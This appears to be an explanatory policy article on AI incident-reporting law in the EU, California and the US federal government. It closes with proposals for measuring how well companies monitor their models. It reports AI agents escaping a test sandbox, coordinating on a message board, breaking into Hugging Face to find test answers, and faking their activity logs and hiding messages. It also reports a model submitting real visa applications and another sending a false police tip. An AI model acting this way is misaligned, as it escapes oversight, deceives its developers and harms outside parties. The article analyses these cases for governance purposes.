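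Separate duties already apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this category. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of these models and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incidents.

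Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They are also expected to monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and analysis of logs that protects privacy, but the Code does not specify what share of the logs to analyse. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

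### State laws in the US

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them that September with SB 53.

Under California's SB 53, developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Members of the public can also report incidents, which helps when a victim notices an attack before the developer does. Cal OES also receives periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, according to its page on the law, *California Cybersecurity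 Integration Center*.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not specify how much of a model's activity they must monitor. The public will not see individual incident reports, because the Legislature exempted them from the state's public-records law. The state may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, even if the reports then no longer go to California.

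Illinois's SB 315 sets the same 72-hour deadline as New York's RAISE Act. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so the new laws will speed up reporting but won't make more incidents reportable.

### The White House demand and the federal practices

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has acted outside its test environment. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's live website. The model had been told to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

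*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the government's response on 9 October. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that it named no penalties or means of enforcement. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process.

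The next day NIST published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA for training and testing AI agents, not for monitoring released products. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains their main new term, the "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions are the main cause.

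The practices also define near misses as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. SB 53 requires much less, since a report under the state laws needs little more than a date and a brief summary.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under California law

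OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these thresholds because it was serious but caused no physical injuries. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. The agents exploited an unknown flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

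At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, starting at bodily injury, which the hack did not cause. The fourth covers deceptive models and has three conditions, all of which an incident must meet:

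| Condition | Reasons to think the hack met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means to solve the task |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company | It happened during a hacking test with the safety filters off |
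| It demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | The agents broke into a company without human help | The damage was limited and nobody was injured |

KQED reads the second condition as excluding the test altogether. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because the condition excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". The evidence for deception has also grown since Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. METR's report on the faked logs came out in late August, after Snow had spoken.

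Snow's conclusion is still defensible because of the third condition. But that condition is a poor test for reporting, because a developer must decide what an incident implies about the risk of mass death before anyone outside has seen the evidence. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of a report is to produce that evidence.

According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout so far has clearly met California's threshold for mandatory reporting. The state can still sue over an incident that falls below that threshold. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a hack by its AI agent, blaming a lack of safeguards (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)).

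### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the company had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention hacking, and the intrusion caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that this intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be.

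A second problem is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told the press that the Act therefore does not cover incidents during testing. If they are right, providers would not have to report events like the Hugging Face intrusion or Anthropic's four incidents, all of which happened in tests.

The AI Office is nevertheless investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the office's first such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

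OpenAI seems to interpret its reporting duty narrowly. In September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed no formal report about agents that in May targeted RubyGems, an online software registry (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Independent researchers had revealed the episode. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. It also did not report its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board.

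### A study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz examined whether reports of AI failures show any trace of monitoring duties. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and selected those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned governance after release. Removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes left 480 incidents. They then searched the reports with software, mostly by keyword, for signs of compliance with the EU's AI Act and data protection law (GDPR), and with NIST's voluntary risk framework.

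In 77.1% of incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Among the incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to the authorities. Companies recalled, suspended or withdrew the system in 57.5% of cases, but mostly after the harm had happened. For the 219 incidents that the GDPR covered, the public record usually contained too little information to judge.

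These figures do not show how often companies break the law. The duties in Articles 72 and 73 were not yet in force, and many of the incidents happened outside the EU. News stories about a faulty system rarely mention the maker's monitoring plan, so the software could have missed a good plan. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding of non-compliance.

In a study of 480 incidents, companies' own monitoring caught only 24. Of these, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But one of the signs of compliance was how the incident came to light, so an incident that a company found itself was likely to count as monitored by definition. The count of 24 is more informative, although it is probably too low because companies can fix what they find without telling anyone.

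### Why a duty to report needs a duty to look

Two companies might each have 20 reportable incidents a year among 100 million records. The first screens every record, finds and reports 17 of the incidents, and may face fines or lawsuits. The second reads a random 1% of its records and has an 82% chance of finding no incidents, even if its readers recognise every case they see. If it finds none, it can truthfully say that it knows of none, and it cannot miss a reporting deadline that starts only when it discovers an incident.

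Higher fines for failing to report give companies more reason not to look for problems, unless there is also a penalty for failing to look. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment reveals, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do them badly or skip them.

Outsiders provide some protection. Hugging Face caught its intruders without OpenAI's help, and a company that ignores its own logs risks learning about an incident from the press. But victims often don't notice intrusions. The first two organisations that Anthropic contacted about Claude's intrusions hadn't noticed them.

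Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state cannot tell from a lack of incident reports, because it would receive none from either careful companies that had no incidents or careless companies that had many.

### Proposals for reform

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it became law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen the law. OpenAI's amendments would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Cobo, a company that sells digital wallets for AI agents.

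GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends rules specifying the data that companies must preserve, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and independent investigations of the most serious events. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the repairs had been made.

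The Hugging Face case shows why the investigators need legal powers. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the incident, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, supports SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while governments check their claims, and adds that California needs more capacity for these checks.

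Companies can also set their own rules. OpenAI now promises to disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases that involve other organisations can take longer. Like the legal deadlines, these deadlines apply only to incidents the company has discovered.

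### Cost, confidentiality and too many reports

The cost of writing reports is a weak reason not to require them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a short notice first and a full account after dealing with the emergency, or cover less urgent events in periodic reports. Monitoring costs much more than reporting, so a minimum standard for monitoring should depend on the risk. Screening every action is reasonable for an agent in a hacking test, while a sample may be enough for an assistant that answers questions about refunds.

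Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a frank report may reveal a security flaw, a trade secret or a user's conversation. Hoefer points out that it may also show a plaintiff or prosecutor what a company knew and when. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and GovAI proposes to test "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early, candid reports. Such protection should cover only the report. If it also covered the incident, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting quickly.

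Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. If 20 companies each reported 50 near misses a week, a regulator would receive 52,000 a year. Reading them at an hour each would take about 30 full-time staff. The regulator could instead read every report of a serious incident and a random sample of 400 near misses, which would be enough to estimate the share of near misses with a particular cause to within about five percentage points.

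### What a regulator could check

A regulator can judge how well a company monitors its systems without reading millions of conversations. No rule in force sets a minimum for coverage, sensitivity or time to discovery, but a company could report all three, and a regulator could check them.

The company would state what share of each type of traffic its monitors receive, and the regulator would check that figure against customers' bills or the amount of computing used.

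If the company reads only a sample of its records, the regulator also needs to know that the company did not deliberately choose harmless ones. The company could first send the regulator a digital fingerprint of its complete list of record numbers, which would reveal any later change to the list. The regulator would then supply a random number, and agreed software would use it to select the records. An inspector with access to the list could repeat the draw and confirm that the company had read the right records.

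Inspectors could measure what the monitors miss by having people read a random sample of unflagged records, or by planting artificial incidents. If the company caught 80 out of 100 planted incidents, its sensitivity to incidents of that kind would be between about 71% and 87%. Real incidents may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

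Measuring time to discovery requires separate dates for when the event happened, when the first alert came, when a person recognised the problem and when it was reported. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before any reporting deadline could have started.

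Average discovery delays can be misleading because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. For last month's incidents, the average includes only those found within a few weeks. Regulators should therefore group incidents by the month in which they happened and keep updating the figures for at least a year.
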